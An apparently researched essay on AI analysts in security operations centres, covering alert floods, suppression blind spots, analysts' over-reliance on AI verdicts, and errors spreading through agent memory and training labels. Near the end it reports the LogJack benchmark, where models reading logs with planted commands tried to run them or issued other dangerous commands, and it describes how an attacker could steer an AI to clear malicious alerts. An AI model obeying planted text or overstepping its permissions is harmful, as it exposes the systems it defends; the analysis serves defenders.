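Real teams rank alerts instead of picking at random. If a good ranking puts all 20 real alerts in the top 1,200, the 3,000 extra ones make no difference. A poor ranking can be worse than picking at random. Suppose the team sorts by severity, the clerk's odd login counts as medium, and the attacker sets off 3,000 alerts that count as high. The false alerts fill all 1,200 places, and the team doesn't get to the clerk's alert that day.

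The attacker's task becomes much easier if the compromised system ranks the queue. The system can put all five alerts from an intrusion at the bottom, so the intruder no longer has to be quiet. It also needs far fewer false alerts. Adding 185 would make the queue 18% longer than usual, which probably wouldn't worry anyone, but at 1,205 alerts the bottom five would go unexamined.

The team can protect itself by reserving some of its time for alerts that separate software picks at random. Suppose it examines the top 1,000 alerts in the ranking and 200 chosen at random from the rest. With 185 extra alerts, only 205 remain below the top 1,000, so the team would almost certainly see at least one of the intruder's five alerts. The attacker would have to go back to a conspicuous flood of false alerts, and even with 3,000 extra, the team would have about a 29% chance each day of finding at least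 one of the five.

An AI analyst may be able to examine all 4,020 alerts, which is a good reason to use one. But if it escalated just 10% of the 3,000 false alerts, people would have 300 more cases to read. More than half of the AI-using teams in Prophet Security's survey require a person to review every verdict, and teams with that rule would still have to review all 4,020.

### Informational denial of service

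A flood of alerts can also make people worse at judging the ones they do open. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, compare this with an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with requests. An informational denial-of-service attack targets the attention of the people on duty. The attacker sends many feints, which are low-effort attacks meant mainly to set off alerts, and hides real attacks among them.

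In one model, an analyst needs uninterrupted time to judge an alert but turns to each new one as it arrives. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and an inspection takes time τ, the chance of finishing before the next interruption is e^(−βτ). With an average of one alert every ten minutes and ten-minute inspections, βτ is 1 and the chance is 37%. If feints triple the alert rate, the chance drops to 5%.

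The proposed remedy is to highlight only one alert in every m and show the others without sound or in a pale colour. The analyst then has m gaps between alerts to work in, and the chance of finishing becomes:

e^(−βτ) × [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

At the tripled rate, highlighting one alert in five raises a highlighted alert's chance of being inspected from 5% to about 82%. Out of every 100 alerts, the analyst finishes about 16 inspections instead of five, but the 80 alerts that aren't highlighted get no inspection.

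Huang and Zhu accept that some alerts will be ignored. In their simulations, risk first falls as the system highlights fewer alerts, then rises once the harm from ignored alerts outweighs the benefit of careful inspection. They call this the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention". It doesn't apply when leaving an alert unexamined is very harmful compared with the value of a correct verdict. In that case, in their model, it is better to look quickly at as many alerts as possible.

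Huang and Zhu argue that ordinary priority levels are not enough against an attacker who designs feints for a particular team. But if the system highlights every fifth alert regardless of its content, a real attack may well be among the other four. In a second paper, *RADAMS* (2021), they therefore adapt the method to each alert's source and apparent importance. The system learns by trial and error how many of the next alerts to play down while the analyst works on the current one. The model also includes stress, which at first improves the analyst's work and then impairs it as alerts pile up.

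In a simulated industrial plant, this method reduced the modelled risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. But when a feint took a tenth of the resources of a real attack, the method brought no benefit once feints made up more than 80% of all attacks. In the queue example, 3,000 feints accompany at most 20 real alerts, so feints make up more than 99% of the total. If the simulation is a fair guide, the method helps least when flooding takes the fewest resources.

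Attackers also face limits. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, the attacker's best strategy was to send roughly equal numbers of each, and costs rose quickly when attacks were sent more often. All of these results come from simulations with assumed costs and inspection times of about 8 to 20 seconds. They don't show how much real analysts, who may spend far longer on a case, would gain from muted alerts.

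### Provoked alerts and invented alerts

Huang and Zhu's feints are real events. If an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database, the detector is right to report it. The attempts leave records and use up some of the attacker's resources. The SOC can block the addresses they come from or change the login page to slow them down. At the Illinois centre, a router has automatically blocked the addresses behind some kinds of alert since 2020.

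A compromised AI defence can raise alerts for events that never happened. The attacker can produce each one with almost no effort and can vary the machine, severity and wording at will, which makes the flood of alerts harder to group or filter. Blocking the address given in a false alert would not stop the flood, and might cut off an innocent supplier. Automatic responses to false alerts can also cause an outage.

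To tell provoked alerts from invented ones, a team can look for the original records in a log store that the AI defence can't edit. If an alert reports 500 failed logins and the sign-in service recorded none, either the alert is false or the records are missing. One mismatch could be a software fault, but several would be a good reason to investigate the AI defence.

Planted text can produce an alert that is partly true and partly false. For example, a single failed login may be real, but text planted in its username field may lead an AI analyst to report a coordinated attack. The security team would find a record of the login, so it also has to check whether that record supports everything in the alert.

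### When people stop believing alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust caused by too many alerts, especially false ones. Burglars exploited something similar long before computers. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that advised tackling an alarm system during a building's normal hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

An attacker could trick a SOC the same way with far fewer alerts than a flood requires. Suppose somebody provokes the same harmless alert about the clerk's account every night for a month. By the time the real intrusion triggers that alert, the analysts may have learned to dismiss it. If an AI analyst consults past cases, each closed case would also give it another reason to dismiss the alert.

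How quickly people lose trust is less certain. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, and wrote that if only 2% were real, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". But no experiments had yet tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes a test with simulated security alerts, of which 50% were false for one group of participants and 86% for the other. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) are more hopeful than Axelsson. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, they suggest, partly from personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like,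 which makes abnormal activity stand out.

Both views could be right. An analyst may learn what is normal from varied harmless alerts, but learn little from a hundred copies of the same alert except to ignore it. A short experiment also can't reproduce months of night shifts. Survey figures suggest that false positives are becoming more common. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, a vendor page, cites a SANS survey in which the share of respondents who encounter false positives "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20% in a year. It also cites another survey in which 66% of false positives came from vendor-supplied rules.

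Defenders can respond to false alerts by waiting for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alert, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Waiting could work well against an intrusion that raises five alerts, but it works badly against one that raises a single alert and finishes within the hour.

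### Grouping alerts and limiting their number

Grouping combines related alerts into one case. If 3,000 alerts all come from the same password-guessing campaign, the team can deal with them together, and the queue returns to about its normal length. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of such methods. It covers DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group once. In its evaluation, DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90%.

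Grouping alerts can also hide the one that matters. In the clerk's case, the password spraying worked on at least one of the two hundred accounts. If software combines all the alerts into one case called "password spraying, 200 accounts", an analyst may close it as another failed attempt. The case should prominently show any alert that differs from the rest, such as the successful login here. Ndichu and colleagues note that DeepCASE is vulnerable in theory to an attacker who inserts extra events, and that few studies of alert filters in real use report defences against deliberate evasion.

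A rate limit caps how many alerts one rule or source can put in the queue, say 20 an hour. This stops a crude flood, but if the limit covers a whole rule, an attacker can use it up with harmless alerts so that the rule's alert for the real intrusion never reaches the queue. Separate limits for each account or machine are harder to exploit. It also helps if the software keeps the excess alerts and shows how many there are, so that an analyst who sees 20 alerts from a flood of 3,000 knows about the other 2,980.

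Filters that discard alerts must very rarely discard real ones. Ndichu and colleagues say that a filter in regular use can typically suppress at most 2% of real alerts. At 20 real alerts a day, that limit would allow it to discard one every two and a half days. Random losses at that rate may be tolerable if most intrusions raise several alerts. But an attacker who learns which alerts the filter discards could carry out an intrusion that raises only those.

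### How suppression creates blind spots

Many teams deal with a noisy detection rule by adding an exclusion, or suppression rule, which prevents alerts in certain circumstances. For example, one widely shared rule raises an alert when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of its built-in antivirus program, Defender. Defender upgrades also deleted those tasks and set off the rule, so the rule's maintainers excluded deletions by machine accounts. The fix was sensible, but the rule now also misses an intruder who deletes the tasks through such an account.

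Exclusions tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined 8,234 revisions made over nine years to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The researchers suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted a review.

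The maintainers didn't seem to pay more attention where a mistake would matter most. Seventy-one exclusions applied to rules that were the only ones in the collection covering a particular attack technique, and 63 of them (89%) were still in force. Where other rules covered the same technique, 86% of exclusions were still in force, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An exclusion helps an attacker more when its conditions are easier to meet. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 33% required permission to write to a protected system folder, which an ordinary intruder may not have. But an unprivileged program could meet 64.1% of them just by using a suitable file name. These figures describe a public collection, and a SOC that uses it may have added or removed exclusions. Dhananjeyan also checked the software's classifications without a second reviewer. Even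 so, the researchers expect their count to understate the problem, partly because their method misses cases where one broad exclusion replaces several narrow ones.

An attacker could exploit this habit by provoking a false alert repeatedly until the team suppresses it, then carrying out an intrusion that fits the exclusion. A week of false alerts might create a blind spot that lasts for years. On a platform that tunes its detectors from closed cases, the blind spot could form without anyone writing a rule. Playing an alert down, as Huang and Zhu propose, is safer than suppressing it, provided the alert stays in the records and somebody can find it later.

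Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting any review with exclusions that are broad and easy to meet, which make up 12.3% of those based on file names or locations. The 18.4% that name a specific file in a protected place can stay. Teams could also give each new exclusion an owner and an expiry date, so it lapses unless somebody can explain why it is still needed.

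## Do human analysts catch the AI's errors?

In the invented case, an analyst on the morning shift read the AI's explanation of the clerk's login, found it plausible and moved on. Many organisations rely on analysts to stop a wrong verdict from going further. Experiments suggest that people question an AI's alarms about as much as they would question the same case without the AI, but often accept its verdict that nothing is wrong.

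### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias began in aviation and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the machine's wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the same distinction to study whether AI models trust security tools too much.

An error of omission occurs when the detector stays silent and nobody checks the clerk's login. An error of commission occurs when the AI analyst wrongly reports a break-in and a person locks the account of a clerk who really is travelling. If the AI wrongly closes a case with a tidy explanation and the human analyst accepts it, the mistake has elements of both, because the human follows wrong advice to do nothing.

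People can become much less accurate when an AI they trust is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Human analysts develop the same kind of trust in an AI analyst that has been right for months, and an attacker can exploit it.

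The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if this took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. The evidence on inexperience and time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), so a SOC can't assume that senior staff on a quiet shift will catch the AI's errors.

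### Microsoft's trial

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft trial of its own product, the agent that judges suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes how 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono had randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
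- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails it called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues, so Bono planted two errors in each queue. Bono gave one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation adapted from a similar harmless email, and gave one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queues exactly. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

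| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | Had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Recognised the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Recognised a harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the AI missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Deferring to the AI helped them when it was right. Analysts with AI called only 14% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 35% for those without it.

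Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's alarms without checking them, which is consistent with the aware group spending 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. With groups of this size, even a true difference of 20 percentage points would be compatible with the result.

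The cause of the extra misses is also somewhat uncertain. The aware group saw every falsely cleared email after the five that the agent had flagged, so some people may have relaxed once they reached the second part of the queue. A comparison with the blind group could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono compares these errors only between the aware and control groups.

### Should the agent close its own cases?

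Bono recommends that the agent keep resolving, without human review, the emails it judges harmless. People mostly agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, and reviewing non-malicious emails took up roughly 70% of the aware group's working time in the trial.

The trial's headline result is that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure depends on this policy and assumes the agent makes no errors. In Bono's pessimistic case, where a fifth of emails are malicious, the agent misses a fifth of those, and a fifth of its alarms are false, analysts find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from removing emails from the queue, and the rest comes from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations.

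But the trial's figures suggest that reviewing the emails the agent labels harmless is more useful than Bono allows. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If nobody reviews the other 20, all get through. Reviewers who see the agent's verdict would catch about 11 of the 20, and reviewers who don't see it would catch about 17.

Whether 11 more detections justify the time depends on what else the analysts could do with it. Bono can reasonably answer that the policy does little harm overall, since the analysts without AI caught 79% of malicious emails, which was not statistically significantly different from 70%.

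That answer holds only if the agent's errors are occasional and accidental. The next table applies the trial's rates to an attacker who can get a "not malicious" verdict for every email.

| Who reviews the "not malicious" verdicts? | Attacks caught if the agent clears 20% of them by accident | Attacks caught if the attacker gets all of them cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 0% |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 81% | 54% |
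| Analysts who don't see it | 87% | 83% |

If the agent can close cases it labels "harmless" without human review, this attacker never fails. The agent judges only emails that employees have already reported, so closing the attacker's email also discards an employee's correct suspicion.

The analysts who deferred to the agent weren't necessarily careless. Of 100 emails it cleared in the trial, five were malicious. Going by the control group's rates, an analyst would find about four of those five suspicious, along with 33 of the 95 harmless ones, so only about 11% of the analyst's suspicions (4 out of 37) would be correct. Even with four points for catching an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, analysts could expect to score more by agreeing with the agent.

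This reasoning fails if an attacker can steer the AI's verdict, because the 95% average doesn't hold for the attacker's emails. An analyst who knows only that average has no reason to treat those emails differently.

The 54% in the table may be optimistic. In real use, far fewer than one in twenty cleared emails may be malicious, which would give reviewers even more reason to agree with the agent. A better explanation could also make the false verdict more convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment with 205 people in which those who relied on an AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 out of 7). But changes that fool an AI may look odd to a person.

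An agent may also make many more errors than Microsoft's did on those 93 emails. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models triage alerts in a simulated company. The models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but even when no one tried to influence them, they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. They closed more when a simulated attacker added plausible excuses to the logged data.

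Canale then limited which alerts the model could close. The riskiest went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated high confidence that they were harmless. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the model hid none of the other 25. In three new runs, it hid four attacks. A SOC could let its agent close alerts about routine newsletters but not alerts about the clerk's payments account.

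Bono's policy makes sense for low-stakes email if the agent's errors are accidental. The trial does not support extending it to attacks designed so that the agent will clear them, or to a whole security operations center (SOC). Ndichu and colleagues also found that the research they reviewed does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

### Analysts at work

Bono's analysts used an unfamiliar tool in an online experiment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month study of the SOC at a large American university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts a report on each case. It could not change any system or close a case. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues. Six of them used it on the 108 cases in the study, and three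 people handled 100 of those.

The analysts reused at least some of the companion's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted its recommended action and filed the report without one. They often knew something the companion didn't. For example, it was unsure about 15 alerts involving a kind of network tunnel that students commonly set up, and the analysts closed them as harmless. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as some reassurance that analysts don't trust the companion blindly.

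But the study's figures imply that analysts changed 36 of the companion's verdicts and made 34 of those less serious. They also closed as benign all 38 cases that the companion had called benign. All 38 may well have been harmless, but nobody reinvestigated them to check. The study therefore contains no example of an analyst catching a threat that the companion had wrongly called benign, which is where the Microsoft trial found the danger. In 26 cases, analysts also deleted the companion's statements of doubt, so the case would look more settled to later readers than it did in the companion's output.

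The analysts were warier at first, and used the companion on only three cases in the first four weeks. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and by the last four weeks analysts were using it on almost half of the SOC's cases. Separate software took the screenshots, so the language model couldn't invent them. The screenshots let an analyst confirm a finding at a glance, but they don't show what the companion failed to look for.

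Banstola and colleagues point out that the companion was not an official tool and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful. Analysts may check an approved product less. Towards the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

The most favourable results come from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of Dropzone AI's AI analyst by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the product. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of those with AI reached the right conclusion about the first alert, compared with 68% of those without, and 85% compared with 63% did so for the second. The AI group was 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

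Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, which says Dropzone had no influence on the content (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The task is a bigger limitation. The report, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), covers investigations in which people are needed "to validate a malicious finding". The published accounts mention no planted AI errors, so although the benchmark shows how much a good AI can help analysts, it doesn't show whether they would notice when an AI is wrong.

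Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the AI group wasn't relying on the product too much. It could equally mean that people judge their own accuracy poorly, since the group without AI was just as confident and was wrong about a third of the time.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. The control group in Microsoft's trial missed only 17% of the emails the agent had falsely cleared, which gives a rough idea of the possible benefit.

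Judging emails this way would also create extra work. If analysts judged 100 cleared emails, they would disagree with the agent about roughly 37 of them, and only about four of those would be attacks. Someone would then have to recheck all 37. A second person should preferably do this, because people often change their minds once they see the AI's answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had been least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those who had been most sure did so 36% of the time.

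The remedy doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias. The versions that work best tend to annoy people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A SOC would probably have to reserve the method for its most sensitive accounts and a random sample of closed alerts.

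### Showing confidence and evidence

Showing how confident the AI is seems less promising. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged wording made people accept less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis.

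Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge security alerts with help from an AI. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, and 82% when they could also read a short explanation. The study is small, and its author works for a security vendor. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either display helped people judge alerts better than they would have on their own.

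Analysts also need to know what level of confidence is high enough to close an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate this from the cost of each kind of error. An analyst should escalate an alert if the probability of an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being an attack. That includes even an alert the AI is 85% sure is harmless, because the chance of an attack is still 15%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their method only in simulation, using fixed rules in place of human analysts.

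The rule is useful only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. Small models that Canale trained for triage gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. If an attacker controls the verdict, the stated confidence is no more trustworthy than the verdict itself.

Evidence is more useful when people can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. The screenshots in the university SOC meet that condition, but only for the evidence they show. To catch an omission, an analyst would need an equally quick way to see the relevant raw records, such as every login from the same address that night.

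Experience with the AI's mistakes could help too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin which found that an AI's observed accuracy affects people's trust more than its stated confidence does. But analysts in a SOC often discover a false alarm as soon as they investigate it, whereas a wrong "harmless" verdict may come to light weeks later or never. The AI's "harmless" verdicts will therefore seem more accurate than they are unless somebody deliberately looks for the wrong ones.

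Analysts may also become worse at working without the AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. No comparable figure exists for security analysts, but a team that handles some cases without AI would at least stay in practice for when it has to switch the system off.

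## How does the failure of one AI defence spread to others?

In the invented case, the morning analyst accepted the wrong verdict on the clerk's login. The AI analyst also used it as a reason to close two more alerts, and the detector learned from it to give similar logins less weight. A failure can also spread when an attacker misuses a defence's permissions, or when automatic responses act on the defence's false alerts. In a common-cause failure, several defences fail together because they share a model, a vendor or a data source.

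### When one model relies on another's verdict

In many security systems, one program uses another's output as evidence. A detector's alert might go to an agent that summarises it, then to another that decides what to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if the receiving agent accepts a wrong output, the error can spread unnoticed and often has wider consequences at each step. It cites Barrak's study of a planning agent, an executing agent and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

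*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a group of agents can come to agree on a falsehood. Each agent reads what the others have written, so an agent that adopts a false claim repeats it to the others. In the model, the group has reached a false consensus once the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds. Five agents that all call the clerk's login harmless may therefore be relying on the same mistaken source.

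In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested whether false notes from another security tool would mislead language models. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a function with a known security flaw and the version in which developers had fixed it. A model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable, usually with notes from a code analyser about which safety checks were present. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either listing a missing check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

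False assurances cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven configurations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. For one DeepSeek model, they raised accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

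The DeepSeek model could have caught most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But in the ordinary audits, it openly disputed only 28% of the false assurances, compared with 80% of the false alarms. An alarm about a missing check gives the model something specific to look for, whereas it is less likely to keep looking after being told that all is well.

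Instructions to be more careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that remedy, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be chance. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared every claim with the code, and the audit then received the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained six points, which was not statistically significant.

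These results concern code review and may apply only partly to alerts. A closed case recording that the clerk was travelling is also an assurance, and it gives a second model the same reason to stop investigating. But in code review, everything needed to refute the false notes was in the function, which had at most 150 lines in the main tests. The evidence against a wrongly closed alert may be in a log that nobody has opened, so a separate check would have to run new searches as well as reread the case.

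*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a test in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, triaged 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. When the model reviewed its own decisions in the same session, it corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. A more elaborate method, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its decisions, corrected 25 errors and introduced 132.

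The researchers then gave the final decision to a separate judge, which worked from the evidence, the proposed decision and another agent's objections. The judge overturned 31 decisions, all correctly. In each case, the first agent had mistaken harmless activity for an attack. The judge never corrected a decision that dismissed a real attack, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate check catches this kind of error.

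False alarms can also spread between machines if nobody checks them. The best-known examples involve ordinary antivirus products and long predate AI analysts. In Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky describes creating 20 harmless files, adding fake detections for ten of them to its own product, and repeatedly uploading all 20 to VirusTotal, a site that runs many companies' scanners. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky attributes some of those detections to over-sensitive rules and others to copying.

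The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test in which half of the antivirus products were flagging Dr.Web's harmless files within a week. An attacker could exploit this copying between vendors. Anonymous former Kaspersky employees had told Reuters that the company did so to sabotage rivals, but its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied it.

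Antivirus companies had a reason to copy each other's alarms, because a product that missed files its rivals flagged looked bad in magazine tests, even if the files were harmless. A SOC that buys an AI analyst to shorten its queue wants fewer alarms, so false reassurance seems more likely to spread there.

### When errors become memory or training data

An agent that consults past cases can repeat a wrong verdict long after the original alert. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted distorted records in the memory of a model that handles text and images. The distorted records raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

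Distorted records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the model had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. An AI analyst that reopens the sign-in records for each new alert should therefore be much safer than one that reads only its summary of the clerk's earlier case.

Deleting a bad record may not stop the error from returning. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent infers a rule from its experience, acts on it, and stores a record of what it did. Later it infers the rule again from those records. Suppose the AI analyst concludes from the clerk's case that night-time logins from new countries usually mean travel, and closes thirty more alerts for that reason. If somebody deletes the rule, the thirty closed cases remain, and the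 AI analyst can relearn the rule from them.

Wang and colleagues tested agents built on three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. Agents that kept both raw records and inferred rules did worse than agents with raw records alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, although some differences were small. The researchers propose keeping the records but writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. With one model, this raised the success rate on household tasks to 54.7%, compared with 33.3% for the agent that kept its rules. They also found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with the loop but don't prove it.

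The loop could be harder to break in a SOC. Each record in those tests included whether the agent had succeeded, so a bad rule would lead to repeated recorded failures. But an AI analyst that wrongly closes an alert usually records a success. Human checks don't fully solve this either, since *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes some wrong records as inevitable even when people inspect the agent's work.

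Verdicts can also become training labels. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) presents a system in which analysts add and correct labels in a shared store. Each day, software measures the detector's accuracy against that store, and if accuracy falls below 90%, it trains replacements on the same labels. This works well if the labels are right. But if analysts have approved the AI's wrong verdicts, a detector that repeats those mistakes will score higher than one that correctly flags similar attacks.

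Learning from its own verdicts doesn't always harm a detector. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. Retrained on its own labels, the detector scored 99.7%, as good as with true labels. It did worse when it started with too little data or retrained too rarely. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that an Android malware detector also tolerated many wrong labels. With up to 20% of labels flipped at random, it kept an F1 score above 88%. (The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

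Both results are reassuring about scattered, accidental errors. But errors caused by an intruder would all concern the same kind of activity, so they could create a blind spot for that activity while barely affecting the overall score, as data poisoning did in the experiment by Spelter and colleagues. An intruder who can repeatedly cause a wrong verdict might create the same kind of blind spot without accessing the training data.

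### When an attacker uses the defence's permissions

An attacker who compromises a defence that can change other systems can use it to reach them. The defence might be able to add an exclusion to a detector, unlock an account or switch off a laptop's sensor, and other defences would then miss attacks too. Stolen access can have similar effects. In 2026, an attack on the security scanner Trivy spread to LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models.

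In the LogJack benchmark from April 2026, Shah gave eight models logs containing planted commands and asked them to investigate and fix problems in cloud systems. The models had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands so that none ran. Each model faced 32 planted texts five times, for 160 trials per model. The share of trials in which a model tried to carry out the planted command ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86% (Llama 3.3 70B).

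Spotting an attack did not ensure safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text had probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 128 attacks, but the planted text's effect on it is less clear. It issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so at least some of these commands look like ordinary overeagerness.

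In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious command and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software hadn't intercepted it. Someone reading a log of that decision would see an agent that had detected an attack and dealt with it.

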